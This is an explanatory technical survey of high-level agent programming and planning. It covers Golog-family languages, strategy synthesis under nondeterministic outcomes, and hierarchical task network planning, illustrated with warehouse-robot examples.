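The saving can be large. Suppose the warehouse robot delivers ten boxes in a fixed order, the program checks for breakages only at the end, and the interpreter always tries `True?` before wrapping. It will go through all 1,024 combinations before it reaches the one that wraps everything. The author could instead search each delivery separately:

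```
Σ[ deliver(b1) ; ¬Broken(b1)? ] ; Σ[ deliver(b2) ; ¬Broken(b2)? ] ; ...
```

The interpreter now tries two options for each box, or 20 in total. This works because the deliveries don't affect one another. If there were only enough wrapping for one box, and b1 were sturdy enough to survive a drop without it, a search confined to the first delivery might still wrap b1 and leave nothing for b2. De Giacomo and Levesque say it is an open problem what an agent would need to know to confirm quickly that an action is a sound first step towards a distant goal.

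### Sensing while the program runs

Online execution suits agents that gather information as they act. After a sensing action, the interpreter adds the result to the history and uses it to choose the next step. An offline interpreter doesn't have the result, so it must plan for every possible one. De Giacomo and Levesque's interpreter does this inside a Σ block, where it requires the rest of the program to succeed whichever of two values a sensor returns. With ten sensing actions in a row, it could have to check 1,024 combinations of results. If the program repeats a loop until a sensor reports success, the number of rounds to plan for isn't known in advance.

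There is also a logical trap. In their account of IndiGolog, De Giacomo and colleagues give this example:

```
Σ[ (a | senseP) ; if P then b else c ]
```

The agent doesn't know whether P is true. The definition of Σ above still allows it to do a, because one of the two branches will certainly be right afterwards, and the definition doesn't require that the agent can tell which. After doing a, the agent can't tell which branch to take, so it gets stuck. It would have known if it had done senseP first.

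*On the Semantics of Deliberation in IndiGolog* therefore requires the lookahead to produce a plan that the agent can follow without further deliberation. Here the plan would be to sense P, then do b if P is true and c if it is false. The simpler operator is adequate when the agent will know whether each test is true by the time it reaches that test, and programmers can often arrange this by putting the sensing actions early enough.

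### Concurrency, interrupts and outside events

ConGolog, which came before IndiGolog and supplies most of its constructs, lets one program contain several processes. The construct `δ₁ ‖ δ₂` runs two programs concurrently by interleaving their steps, so only one primitive action happens at a time. For example, `(a ; b) ‖ c` can run its actions in the order abc, acb or cab. A process that reaches an impossible action or a false test is blocked and waits while the others continue, whereas in plain Golog the same execution would fail.

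De Giacomo and colleagues use blocking to coordinate two robots that lift a table, one at each end. Both run the same loop, in which a robot waits until its end is not too far above the other and then raises it by a fixed amount. If the ends may differ by at most 5 cm and each lift adds 2 cm, a robot waits until its end is no more than 3 cm higher. The other robot might act between the test and the lift, but it can only raise its own end, which makes this robot's lift safer. De Giacomo and colleagues sketch a proof that the table stays level enough in every complete execution, whatever order the robots act in.

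Interleaving causes a problem for "if" and "while". Passing a test counts as a step, so another process could make the condition false before the body begins. ConGolog has its own versions of both constructs, which combine the test and the first step of the body into one unit.

Processes can have different priorities. In `δ₁ ⟩⟩ δ₂`, δ₂ runs only when δ₁ has finished or is blocked. An interrupt, written `⟨φ → δ⟩`, runs δ whenever φ is true and no process with a higher priority can act. Lespérance shows how much this improves a lift controller. In the Golog version, the lift serves all the calls, returns to the ground floor and stops, and it ignores any button someone presses after that. The ConGolog version is:

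```
⟨ some call button is on → serve the best floor ⟩
⟩⟩
⟨ the lift is above floor 1 → go down one floor ⟩
```

The lift now heads for the ground floor only while nobody is calling it. The programmer handles emergency calls by adding another interrupt at a higher priority.

A button press is an exogenous action, one outside the agent's control. ConGolog represents exogenous actions with an extra process that runs concurrently with the agent's program and can perform any number of them at any time. This is useful for simulation but works badly with offline search, because the search can "solve" a task by assuming that someone presses the right button at the right moment, just as it can assume a lucky result when a coin flip is modelled as two actions. Lespérance calls the combination of this process and offline search strange, and recommends IndiGolog for such cases.

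IndiGolog's interpreter adds each event to the history when it occurs, rather than choosing the events itself. If an event occurs while the interpreter is reasoning about the next step, it starts again from the updated history. When a Σ search finds a path, the interpreter stores it and follows it without further reasoning, unless an event makes the actual situation differ from the expected one. In *Integrating Planning into Reactive High-Level Robot Programs*, Lespérance and Ng improve how the interpreter replans after such changes and let it plan against a simulated environment.

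### Systems that have run on Golog

Levesque and Lakemeyer say that a museum tour-guide robot, described by its builders in 1999, is perhaps the most impressive demonstration of this approach. Researchers have also used Golog-family languages to control LEGO Mindstorms robots, small ER1 robots and robot footballers. The limits of lookahead are clearest in football, because a player has very little time to think between actions.

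The largest program that Levesque and Lakemeyer mention is a banking agent written in 40 pages of Golog. They say it would have been "completely infeasible" as a planning problem. That seems plausible for a program of this length, but they base the claim on judgement rather than a trial with a planner.

De Giacomo and colleagues describe an IndiGolog system by de Leoni and colleagues for coordinating an emergency response. In the example, team members travel to a site, take photographs and survey it, and the program repeats this until it has at least seven photographs that are good enough. For each list of tasks, the program picks someone who is idle and able to do all of them. The highest-priority interrupt checks for outside events that have changed something the process relies on. If it finds one, a Σ search looks for actions that restore the expected state.

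The system's designers can choose which actions that search may use. Allowing any action makes it a full planning problem. When someone has moved out of radio contact, a narrower search can be limited to moving idle team members until everyone is connected again.

These systems show that Golog programs can control real robots and sizeable software agents, but they give little evidence of how well the approach scales. De Giacomo and colleagues report that speed has not been a problem in robotics or workflow management. They also say that nobody had analysed in detail how many agents or messages their platform could handle, and that its lookahead, written in Prolog, is relatively inefficient.

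## How can a Golog program be carried out when outcomes are uncertain?

The action theory in the Golog examples gave every action a single outcome, so an unwrapped box always broke when the robot dropped it. In the original warehouse it may or may not break. Here is one delivery reduced to its essentials:

```
pickup(b1) ; ( True? | wrap(b1) ) ; drop(b1) ; ¬Broken(b1)?
```

There are three ways it can go:

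| What the robot does | What happens at the drop | Last test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pick up, drop | b1 stays intact | passes |
| pick up, drop | b1 breaks | fails |
| pick up, wrap, drop | b1 stays intact | passes |

The relation Do accepts both the first row and the last, so an interpreter that tries `True?` first can return a plan that relies on the unwrapped box surviving. De Giacomo and Lespérance point out that Do implicitly assumes that the environment cooperates with the agent.

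### Separating the action from the reaction

Their solution, the nondeterministic situation calculus (2021), adds an argument to every action for the environment's reaction. The agent chooses drop(b1), which is an agent action. The environment completes it to drop(b1, safe) or drop(b1, breaks), which are system actions. For the warehouse, the axioms could be:

```
PossAgent(drop(b), h) ≡ Holding(b, h)
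Poss(drop(b, e), h)   ≡ Holding(b, h) ∧ (e = safe ∨ (e = breaks ∧ ¬Wrapped(b, h)))
Broken(b, do(a, h))   ≡ a = drop(b, breaks) ∨ Broken(b, h)
```

The robot may drop any box it holds. The reaction "safe" is always available, and "breaks" is available only if the box is unwrapped.

Whoever writes such a theory must check two conditions. First, a system action must be possible only when the corresponding agent action is, so that whether the agent can act doesn't depend on a reaction that hasn't happened yet. Second, whenever the agent action is possible, at least one reaction must be possible too, or the environment could block the action by having no response to it.

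Each system action still has exactly one result. A situation is therefore still a history, now including the reactions, and successor state axioms and regression work as before. But formulas can now represent the agent's actions as angelic choices and the reactions as demonic ones. Earlier work by Reiter attached probabilities to the outcomes instead, but De Giacomo and Lespérance note that the programs in that work were deterministic, so nature made all the choices.

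### Forcing a program to completion

De Giacomo and Lespérance replace Do with a relation called AgtCanForce(δ, h), which holds if the agent can make sure that program δ, started in situation h, runs to its end. It is the smallest relation that satisfies two rules:

```
AgtCanForce(δ, h)  if  Final(δ, h)
AgtCanForce(δ, h)  if  ∃a ∀e ∃δ′ [ Trans(δ, h, δ′, do(a(e), h)) ∧ AgtCanForce(δ′, do(a(e), h)) ]
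```

Here a ranges over the agent actions that δ can take next, and e over the reactions possible at that point. The agent can force completion if the program may already stop, or if some action leaves the agent able to force completion whichever reaction follows. A companion relation, AgtCanForceBy, also specifies the strategy the agent uses. If every action has only one possible reaction, AgtCanForce(δ, h) holds exactly when Do(δ, h, h′) holds for some h′, so the new definition extends the old one.

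The word "smallest" matters because it excludes a strategy that always has a legal next step but never finishes. It also excludes strategies that finish only if bad outcomes eventually stop occurring. De Giacomo and Lespérance do not assume fairness, the condition that an outcome that remains possible must eventually occur. If a grip could fail every time, "grip again until it holds" would not guarantee success. This is why the tower of blocks in the introduction allows only one failed grip per block.

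### From a program to a game

To compute AgtCanForce, we can turn the program into a graph. Each node is a program that may remain to be run, and each edge is an agent action with the condition under which the program allows it. In this version of Golog a test is not a step of its own. The program passes it while taking the next action or while stopping. The delivery program has four nodes:

| Node | What remains | Next actions | May stop when |
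| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P0 | pick up; wrap or skip; drop; check | pick up, to P1 | never |
| P1 | wrap or skip; drop; check | wrap, to P2; drop, to P3 | never |
| P2 | drop; check | drop, to P3 | never |
| P3 | check | none | b1 is intact |

The action theory specifies what the actions do, which the graph leaves out. We combine the two by pairing each node with a state of the world. This gives a game in which the agent picks an action, the environment picks a reaction, and the agent wins if it reaches a position where the program may stop. Two histories that lead to the same state with the same program remaining count as one position, so with finitely many fluents there are finitely many positions.

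We solve the game backwards. The winning set starts with the positions where the program may stop. In each round, we add every position from which some action leads into the set however the environment reacts. We finish when a round adds no positions.

| Position | Node | State of b1 | Moves | Joins the winning set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | P0 | on the shelf, unwrapped, intact | pick up, to 2 | round 3 |
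| 2 | P1 | in the hand, unwrapped, intact | wrap, to 3; drop, to 5 or 6 | round 2 |
| 3 | P2 | in the hand, wrapped, intact | drop, to 4 | round 1 |
| 4 | P3 | put down, wrapped, intact | stop | at the start |
| 5 | P3 | put down, unwrapped, intact | stop | at the start |
| 6 | P3 | put down, unwrapped, broken | none | never |

Position 2 doesn't qualify in round 1, because dropping the box there can lead to position 6. It qualifies in round 2, because the agent can wrap the box instead. The starting position qualifies in round 3, so the agent can force completion. The strategy is the list of moves that made each position qualify: pick up, wrap, drop.

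Position 6 is a dead end, where the program can neither stop nor continue. The 2026 paper by De Giacomo and colleagues, which introduced the three warehouse programs, leaves moves into dead ends out of its formal definition of the game. A solver has to count such a move as a loss, as AgtCanForce does, because deleting position 6 would make dropping the unwrapped box look safe.

The solver for a game like this either finds a strategy that guarantees the whole goal or returns none. If the robot has two boxes to deliver but only enough wrapping for one, the solver returns no strategy, even though the robot could guarantee that one box arrives intact. For specifications written as temporal formulas, *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) proposes giving the synthesiser several specifications and having it find a strategy that guarantees as many as possible. A further version also uses the environment's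 observed behaviour, and always does at least as well.

### Three versions of the game

Three recent papers build on this construction. Hofmann and Claßen add a temporal formula that the execution must satisfy. *Strategic Reasoning over Golog Programs in the Nondeterministic Situation Calculus* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Mancanelli, 2026) allows an unlimited number of objects and gives the environment its own program. De Giacomo and colleagues restrict the problem to a finite world and determine exactly how hard it is there.

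| | Hofmann and Claßen | De Giacomo, Lespérance and Mancanelli | De Giacomo and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | the program ends and the trace satisfies an LTLf formula | the program ends | the program ends |
| Objects | unlimited, in a restricted logic | unlimited | a fixed, finite number |
| Environment | acts any number of times in a row | reacts once to each agent action | reacts once to each agent action |
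| Procedure | always stops with a correct answer | correct if it stops | always stops with a correct answer |

### Unlimited objects

When there may be infinitely many objects, nobody can list the positions of the game. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Mancanelli instead attach a formula to each node of the program graph, describing all the states from which the agent can force completion. Every label starts as "false". In each round, the procedure takes the current labels and regresses them through each action and each possible reaction, which gives the states from which one more action is enough. For a delivery of any box b, the labels settle as follows:

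| Node | The agent can force completion when |
| --- | --- |
| P3 | b is intact |
| P2 | the robot holds b, and b is wrapped and intact |
| P1 | the robot holds b, and b is intact |
| P0 | the robot can pick up b, and b is intact |

Regressing "b is intact" through the reaction "breaks" gives "false", so the label of P2 includes "wrapped" to make that reaction impossible. The label of P1 doesn't include "wrapped", because the robot can still wrap the box at that point. These four formulas cover a warehouse of any size.

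The procedure stops when a round leaves every label logically equivalent to its previous version, and its answer is then correct. But it may never stop. For example, if a program removes boxes from a shelf one by one until the shelf is empty, with no limit on how many boxes there might be, the label of its first node is "there are no boxes" after one round, "there is at most one box" after two, "there are at most two" after three, and so on forever. No procedure can avoid this for every program, since the general problem is undecidable. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Mancanelli list some conditions that guarantee termination, such as a bound on how many objects the fluents can describe at any one time. They prove that the method is correct but report no implementation.

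One example is a robot that takes coffee from a kitchen to several offices behind locked doors. The robot can press a button, but the environment determines which door opens. The robot's program presses the button until an office without coffee is open, delivers a cup there, and repeats this until every office has one. If the environment could keep opening the same door, the robot could not guarantee that its program would finish. The environment's program therefore allows a door to open only while a counter for that door is below its limit.

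Writing the environment's program separately makes clear which lines are instructions to the agent and which are assumptions about the world. The guarantee holds only if the environment follows its program. If one door is jammed, the agent may press the button forever.

### A temporal goal and a shared program

Hofmann and Claßen put the agent's actions and the environment's actions in one program. At each step, a policy selects a set of actions and the environment picks one of them. The policy must include every environment action that the program allows at that point, so the agent can never prevent one. In their dishwasher example, one process collects dirty dishes while a concurrent process, controlled by the environment, leaves new ones in any room. The environment may leave several dishes before the robot gets to move, which a game with alternating turns doesn't represent. Hofmann and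 Claßen assume that the environment eventually stops leaving dishes.

Because the program constrains both sides, it also limits the failures it models. In their warehouse program, an accidental drop can happen only right after the robot takes a box from the shelf, because the program includes a drop only at that point. The policy has no guarantee if the robot drops a box later, on the way to the other shelf.

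Each position stores the remaining program and whatever part of the temporal formula the rest of the run still has to satisfy. The algorithm finds that part by splitting the formula into what must hold now and what must hold from the next state on. For example, "eventually p" is true now if p is true now, or if "eventually p" is true from the next state on. Reaching a position where the formula is satisfied isn't enough to win the game, because the environment may act again and leave another dirty dish. The algorithm therefore guesses a set of good stopping positions and checks that the agent can always reach that set and return to it after any disturbance. In the worst case, it has to try every candidate set.

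The positions are finite in number only under three restrictions:

- Formulas use at most two variables, though they may count objects ("at most three boxes").
- The effects on a fluent may not depend, directly or in a circle, on that same fluent to determine which objects change.
- Every action in the program names its objects, so the program can pick only from a listed set.

Under these restrictions, the infinitely many possible worlds fall into finitely many classes, and worlds in the same class behave alike with respect to the program and the formula. Checking whether all of a program's executions satisfy a formula is a special case of synthesis, and dropping any one restriction makes this check undecidable.

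In return, the initial state doesn't have to be fully known. A box in their warehouse may hold any number of objects, and the theory doesn't specify which of them are fragile. However, the policy takes the actual world as an input, so the actions it prescribes may depend on what is in the box. A robot that can't see inside may be unable to follow the policy. De Giacomo and Lespérance note that their own definition has the same difficulty, because with incomplete information a strategy may exist for each possible world without the agent knowing which one to use.

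The method is also slow. With one box, the warehouse game had 162 positions and took 12 seconds. With two boxes it had 7,584 and took 3.7 hours, and with three it hit the four-hour limit. In the dishwasher example, one room and two dishes took 155 seconds, and two rooms with two dishes exceeded two hours. Hofmann and Claßen partly attribute this to symmetry, because the program considers the boxes in every order even though the order doesn't affect the task.

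### Golog as a specification language

With a fixed set of objects and a fully known initial state, every fluent becomes a true-or-false proposition, and "pick a box" becomes a choice between b1, b2 and so on. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that solving the game is sound and complete in this setting, meaning it finds a strategy exactly when one exists. They then treat a Golog program as a specification and compare it with temporal logic.

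The comparison is with linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which extends LTLf with patterns like those in Golog. For example, LDLf can express "every second action is a grip check" by repeating the pattern "any action, then a grip check", but LTLf cannot express this. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a trace one step at a time, and LDLf can describe exactly the sets of traces that such machines can recognise.

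De Giacomo and colleagues show that their version of Golog has the same expressive power as automata. They translate any program into a grammar for a set of traces that an automaton can recognise, and they turn an automaton into a program with one procedure for each state. Each procedure does an action, tests which fluents are now true, and calls the procedure for the automaton's next state. If its own state is accepting, the procedure may also stop. A procedure may call another only as its last step, which keeps the number of remaining programs finite. Without procedures, the programs they consider could describe only some of the sets of traces that automata recognise.

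Synthesis time grows linearly with the length of the program but can grow exponentially with the number of fluents in the domain. Each node in the program graph corresponds roughly to a place in the program's text, so the number of nodes and edges grows in proportion to the text. The game has at most one position for each combination of node and state, and solving it takes time proportional to its size. With n fluents there can be 2ⁿ states. In the delivery example, three fluents (held, wrapped and broken) give eight states, which with four nodes makes at most 32 positions, of which six are reachable. Doubling the program's length would roughly double that limit, and so would adding one fluent.

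Synthesis from a temporal formula is also exponential in the domain, and it can be doubly exponential in the formula. The synthesiser must first convert the formula into an automaton. *A Tableau Construction for Finite Linear-Time Temporal Logic* (2019) gives a method for LTLf that needs up to 2ⁿ states for a formula of length n. This automaton is nondeterministic, so it accepts a trace if any of its possible runs accepts, and the right run may depend on how the trace continues. An agent can't choose that run in advance because the environment hasn't reacted yet. The synthesiser therefore has to make the automaton deterministic by tracking every set of states it could be in, and 2ⁿ states have 2 to the power 2ⁿ such sets. For n = 5, that is 32 states and about 4.3 billion sets. *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) reports the same double exponential for LTL, which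 is interpreted over infinite traces. LDLf synthesis is also doubly exponential in the formula in the worst case.

### Where the saving comes from

Golog avoids the second conversion because the author has to write the program in a deterministic form. De Giacomo and colleagues accept only situation-determined programs, in which an action and its outcome leave just one remaining program that isn't a dead end. Suppose the coffee robot presses a button and waits, and the door to office A or office B opens during the wait:

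```
( press ; wait ; go to A ) | ( press ; wait ; go to B )     not allowed
press ; wait ; ( go to A | go to B )                        allowed
```

Both programs permit the same traces. But in the first, pressing the button leaves two possible remaining programs, and if the interpreter commits to one of them, the other door may open. In the second, the robot chooses after seeing which door is open. The remaining program may depend on the environment's reaction as long as a test distinguishes the cases, as in "move, then change the tyre if it is flat". A synthesiser can check a sufficient condition for this from the program text alone, without using the action theory.

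So the author does some of the work that a synthesiser for temporal formulas has to do, and the program can become much longer as a result. Consider the requirement that the robot's tenth-last action is taking a photo. As a formula this is short: "at some point the robot takes a photo, and exactly nine more actions follow". The obvious program is short too:

```
(any action)* ; photo ; (any action, nine times)
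```

This program is not situation-determined, because after each photo the robot may be at the start of the last nine actions or still in the loop. An equivalent situation-determined program must track which of the last ten actions were photos. There are 1,024 possibilities and each allows different endings, so unless the fluents happen to record this, the program needs at least 1,024 different remainders and must be correspondingly long. For the twentieth-last action, it would need about a million. The programmer could instead add ten fluents to record the photos, but that can multiply the number of states by 1,024, so the domain grows instead of the program. Converting a formula automatically doesn't help either, because the construction described above produces a program about as long as the deterministic automaton, which may already be doubly exponential.

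An author rarely needs an equivalent program, though. This one is short and situation-determined:

```
(any action except photo)* ; photo ; (any action, nine times)
```

It rules out some acceptable traces, because the count has to start from the first photo. If something then forces the robot to continue for more than nine actions, it can't take another photo to restart the count. For many tasks this restriction would be reasonable, and it is the same trade-off as fixing the order of the warehouse deliveries.

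A language that makes synthesis easier doesn't always need longer specifications. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) compares LTL with PPLTL+, a logic built from formulas about the past. The two have the same expressive power, but synthesis takes exponentially less computation in PPLTL+. Some properties need exponentially longer formulas in PPLTL+ than in LTL, while others need shorter ones. De Giacomo and colleagues don't compare lengths in this way for Golog and LDLf, but they show that any program without procedure calls translates directly into an LDLf formula of similar structure.

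The experiments used this translation, so the formulas they tested came from programs that were already determined. For the fixed-order warehouse program with five boxes, the Golog graph had 27 states and the automaton for the formula had 28. For the middle form, the numbers were 23 and 28. The doubly exponential growth never appeared, although the Golog tool was still clearly faster on the more guided warehouse programs. Seeing the theoretical gap in practice would require comparing Golog programs with formulas that people wrote directly.

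## How do hierarchical task networks limit what a planner may do?

A hierarchical task network (HTN) restricts a planner through its methods, which specify how to break compound tasks into smaller ones. In standard HTN planning, every action in a plan has to come from a method, so an author can rule out a behaviour by leaving it out of all the methods.

HTN planners date from the 1970s, but for about twenty years nobody had a precise account of which plans they ought to produce. Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994), in *Semantics for Hierarchical Task-Network Planning*, supplied one, along with a planning procedure that they proved sound and complete. An HTN planner looks for a way to carry out a set of tasks, rather than a way to reach a goal. In one of their examples, a traveller has to go to Las Vegas first, come home last, and in between see a show and get rich, in either order.

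### Tasks, methods and solutions

Geier and Bercher (2011), in *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion*, use a simplified set of definitions:

- A primitive task is an action. It has a precondition, a list of facts it makes true and a list of facts it makes false.
- A compound task is a name for a larger activity, such as "deliver b1", which the agent can't execute directly.
- A task network is a triple (T, ≺, α). T is a finite set of task identifiers, α gives each identifier a task name, and ≺ is a partial order. An ordering constraint t ≺ t′ means that t must come before t′.
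- A method is a pair (c, tn), where c is a compound task and tn is a task network that may replace it.

The identifiers distinguish multiple occurrences of the same name. For example, a robot that delivers two boxes moves to the home shelf twice.

To decompose a compound task, the planner replaces it with a copy of the method's network. The new tasks inherit the ordering constraints of the task they replace. A network is a solution if the planner can produce it from the initial network by decomposition alone, it contains only primitive tasks, and those tasks have at least one order that respects ≺ and in which every action is possible when its turn comes. Höller, Behnke and colleagues, in *Language Classification of Hierarchical Planning Problems*, note that some stricter related formalisms require every permitted order to be executable.

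Here are two methods for delivering a box in the warehouse. Each is totally ordered, and x is the shelf where b starts.

```
method "wrapped" for deliver(b):
    move(x) ; pickup(b) ; wrap(b) ; move(s0) ; drop(b)

method "plain" for deliver(b):
    move(x) ; pickup(b) ; move(s0) ; drop(b)
```

Actions in these definitions have a single outcome, so suppose again that an unwrapped box always breaks when the robot drops it. (Effects can't depend on the state either, so a strict encoding would need separate drop actions for wrapped and unwrapped boxes.)

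Suppose the robot has to deliver b1 and then b2. Here is one full decomposition:

| Step | Task network, in order |
| --- | --- |
| Start | deliver(b1) ; deliver(b2) |
| Use "wrapped" for b1 | move(s1) ; pickup(b1) ; wrap(b1) ; move(s0) ; drop(b1) ; deliver(b2) |
| Use "plain" for b2 | move(s1) ; pickup(b1) ; wrap(b1) ; move(s0) ; drop(b1) ; move(s2) ; pickup(b2) ; move(s0) ; drop(b2) |

The last network is a solution even though b2 breaks, because the robot only had to perform two deliveries and all nine actions are possible in this order. An author who cares about the final state can add a last task whose precondition is the goal, as Geier and Bercher suggest. For example, if the network ends with an "inspect" task that is possible only when every box is home and unbroken, the only solution is the one that wraps both boxes.

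### Deleting a method

Now suppose the author deletes the "plain" method and doesn't bother with an inspection. No solution can drop an unwrapped box, and we can show this without searching for plans:

1. Every action in a solution comes from the initial network or from a method. The initial network contains only deliveries, so every drop(b) comes from the "wrapped" method.
2. That method also puts in a wrap(b) that must come before drop(b). Decomposition never removes an ordering constraint. In fact, as *But It Was True When I Checked* (2026) notes, if u comes before v at any stage, every action that develops from u comes before every action that develops from v.
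3. No action unwraps a box, so b is still wrapped when the robot drops it.

This argument works for any number of boxes, delivered in any order. It also covers boxes sturdy enough to survive a drop, which the robot could leave unwrapped if its goal were "every box home and unbroken". But the argument would fail if the author later added another method that contains a drop, such as one for clearing a shelf. It also applies only to drops that the planner puts in the plan, so a box may still fall if the robot's grip slips on the way home.

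### What interleaving lets in

If the author doesn't order the two deliveries, the planner may mix their steps. There are 252 ways to interleave two sequences of five actions. Because the robot has only one hand and has to be at the right shelf to pick up each box, only four of the 252 are executable. Two of them are the ones we'd expect, with one delivery after the other. Here is one of the other two:

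```
move(s1) ; pickup(b1) ; wrap(b1) ; move(s0) ;
move(s2) ; drop(b1) ;
pickup(b2) ; wrap(b2) ; move(s0) ; drop(b2)
```

The robot brings b1 home, then carries it to s2 and leaves it there. Each delivery still has its five actions in the right order, so this plan is a solution. Both boxes are wrapped, but b1 ends up on the wrong shelf.

For such cases, Erol and colleagues' original definitions include the constraint (n, l, n′), which requires the fact l to be true in every state between task n and task n′. An author could use it to require the robot to stay at the home shelf between the last move of a delivery and the drop. The author could also put the deliveries in order or add the inspection.

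### Planning in execution order

The basic procedure that Erol and colleagues describe may expand compound tasks in any order. After each expansion, it checks whether the tasks interfere with one another. In the Las Vegas example, hiring a car for the journey might use up the money for the show. These conflicts are hard to detect because earlier parts of the plan may still be compound tasks, so the planner often can't determine the state of the world at a given point.

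SHOP2, a planner from the University of Maryland, avoids this by planning tasks in the order in which the agent will carry them out. *SHOP2*, the 2003 paper that describes it, calls this ordered task decomposition. The planner starts with the initial state and an empty plan, and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a task that doesn't have to wait for any other remaining task.
2. If it is primitive, check its precondition in the current state. If the action is possible, add it to the plan and update the state.
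3. If it is compound, choose a method that applies in the current state and replace the task with the method's subtasks.
4. If nothing works, backtrack to an earlier choice.

The planner has finished when no tasks remain. *Task Modifiers for HTN Planning and Acting* (2022) defines a solution recursively for the case where the tasks form a list. If the first task is an action, the planner performs it and solves the rest of the list from the new state. If the first task is compound, the planner replaces it with a method's subtasks and continues.

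Suppose the robot has to deliver b1 and then pass the inspection, and the planner tries "plain" first. It adds four actions and reaches a state in which b1 is broken. This makes the inspection impossible, so the planner backtracks and tries "wrapped". The Golog interpreter backtracks in the same way when it tries `True?` before wrapping. In SHOP2 the author can avoid the wasted work by giving "plain" a precondition, such as "b is sturdy", which the planner can test at once because it knows the current state. *The 3rd International Planning Competition*, a report on the 2002 contest, says that knowing the state also makes it much easier to support numerical calculations and calls to external programs.

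SHOP required tasks to be totally ordered, so it could never interleave two of them. Its successor, SHOP2, allows a partial order and still generates actions in the order they will be executed. SHOP3, a later version that *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* (2020) uses, does the same. An early program of this kind helped Bridge Baron win the 1997 world championship of computer bridge.

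Simple actions can make a domain description longer. For moving blocks on a table, *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014) counts 13 operators and methods plus 6 axioms in SHOP2, compared with three tasks in O-Plan2, an older planner with richer task descriptions. Whoever writes the domain for SHOP2 has to write methods for all the situations that could come up.

### Choosing what to refine with a heuristic

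SHOP2 relies on the author to write methods that guide it towards a good plan. PANDA, a family of planners from Ulm University, relies less on this guidance. Such a planner keeps a collection of unfinished task networks and uses a heuristic, a quick estimate of how much work remains, to decide which one to refine next.

One way to estimate the remaining work is to count the actions that no choice of method can avoid. Both methods for deliver(b) contain four actions: two moves, a pick-up and a drop. A network with ten deliveries left therefore needs at least 40 more actions. If one of these unavoidable actions can never be carried out, perhaps because a shelf is out of reach, the planner can discard the network immediately.

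Good heuristic estimates are harder to get for task networks than in ordinary planning. Ordinary planners often assume that actions never make a fact false, which makes the problem easy. For task networks, even this simplified problem is NP-complete, according to Alford and colleagues (cited by Höller and colleagues), so a heuristic has to simplify it further.

### Methods as grammar rules

A method works like a rule in a formal grammar. Compound tasks correspond to the symbols that a grammar rewrites, primitive tasks to the words that appear in the finished sentence, and the plans to the sentences. The two delivery methods for b1 would be:

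```
deliver(b1)  →  move(s1) pickup(b1) wrap(b1) move(s0) drop(b1)
deliver(b1)  →  move(s1) pickup(b1) move(s0) drop(b1)
```

Höller and colleagues use this likeness to work out which sets of plans a task network can define. They first split the problem in two, since a sequence of actions is a plan exactly when the methods can generate it and each action is possible when its turn comes. The methods can therefore only narrow the set of executable action sequences.

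The smallest relevant class in the comparison is the regular sets, which a finite automaton can recognise. The class of context-free sets is larger. These sets are generated by grammars whose rules each rewrite one symbol regardless of its neighbours. The class of context-sensitive sets is larger still.

| Kind of task network | Sets of plans it can define |
| --- | --- |
| No recursion | only finite sets |
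| Every method totally ordered | exactly the context-free sets |
| Partially ordered, actions without preconditions or effects | all context-free sets and some others, but not all context-sensitive sets |
| Partially ordered, ordinary actions | only context-sensitive sets, and not all of them |

To see what recursion adds, imagine a robot that opens gates on its way into a site and must close the same number on its way out:

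```
patrol  →  open ; patrol ; close
patrol  →  open ; close
```

Each plan consists of one or more "open" actions followed by the same number of "close" actions, with no upper limit. No finite automaton can recognise this set, because it would have to count arbitrarily high. In the finite version of Golog that De Giacomo and colleagues studied, a procedure may call another only as its last step, so this version couldn't express the patrol either. *But It Was True When I Checked* describes a similar restriction for task networks, which are "regular" if each method has at most one compound subtask and that subtask comes last.

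Suppose a north patrol and a south patrol run side by side. The robots may open all the north gates, then open all the south gates, then close the north gates, then close the south gates. A context-free grammar can match openings with closings when one pair sits inside another, but here the pairs cross. Höller and colleagues prove that no context-free grammar defines this set of plans. Listing the possible orders of the subtasks as separate grammar rules doesn't help, because under each rule one patrol would finish before the other started.

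Because of this extra power, no algorithm can always tell whether a task network has a solution. Geier and Bercher show this by adapting an earlier proof by Erol and colleagues. The proof takes two context-free grammars and runs them side by side as two compound tasks. Each time the first grammar produces a symbol, its action sets a fact that records the symbol. The second must then produce the same symbol, because its action has that fact as a precondition. For a shared sentence "ab", the plan is a, a, b, b, with the two grammars taking turns. A solution exists exactly when the grammars have a sentence in common, and whether they do is known to be undecidable. The proof needs both interleaving and recursion, and removing either one makes the problem decidable.

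### Letting the planner add actions

A planner that can use only the author's methods cannot solve a problem if those methods leave out a necessary step. If the only method is "plain" and the plan has to pass the inspection, there is no solution, even though the robot can wrap a box. Task insertion removes this limit by letting the planner add any primitive tasks and ordering constraints after it decomposes the initial network. Here, it can add wrap(b1) between the pick-up and the drop. *Refining HTN Methods via Task Insertion with Preferences* (2019) uses insertion to improve the methods themselves.

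Insertion also undoes what the author achieved by deleting a method. Suppose "wrapped" is the only method again, and there is no inspection. The planner may now produce this plan, in which it has inserted the second and third actions:

```
move(s1) ; pickup(b1) ; drop(b1) ; pickup(b1) ; wrap(b1) ; move(s0) ; drop(b1)
```

The robot breaks the box, then wraps it and delivers the pieces. This counts as a solution because all five actions of the method appear in the right order. With insertion, the network still specifies what a plan must contain, but it no longer rules out other actions. An author who still wants to forbid dropping an unwrapped box has to do so in the action theory, for example by making "b is wrapped" a precondition of drop(b).

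Höller and colleagues show that when the planner may insert actions, task networks can define only regular sets of plans. If actions have no preconditions or effects, the planner can always add one more action to any plan, so a task network can't even define a finite set.

In exchange, it becomes possible to tell whether a solution exists. Geier and Bercher prove this, their main result, by bounding the length of the shortest solution. Let c be the number of compound tasks, k the number of tasks in the largest method, and f the number of facts.

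- Suppose a compound task occurs inside its own decomposition. The planner can cut out everything between the outer and the inner occurrence, since it can put back any actions it still needs by insertion. It repeats this until no compound task occurs inside itself, and at most kᶜ actions remain.
- The planner may have to insert actions before each of these to make it possible. There are only 2ᶠ states, and a sequence that visits the same state twice contains a loop that the planner can remove. Each gap therefore needs at most 2ᶠ actions.

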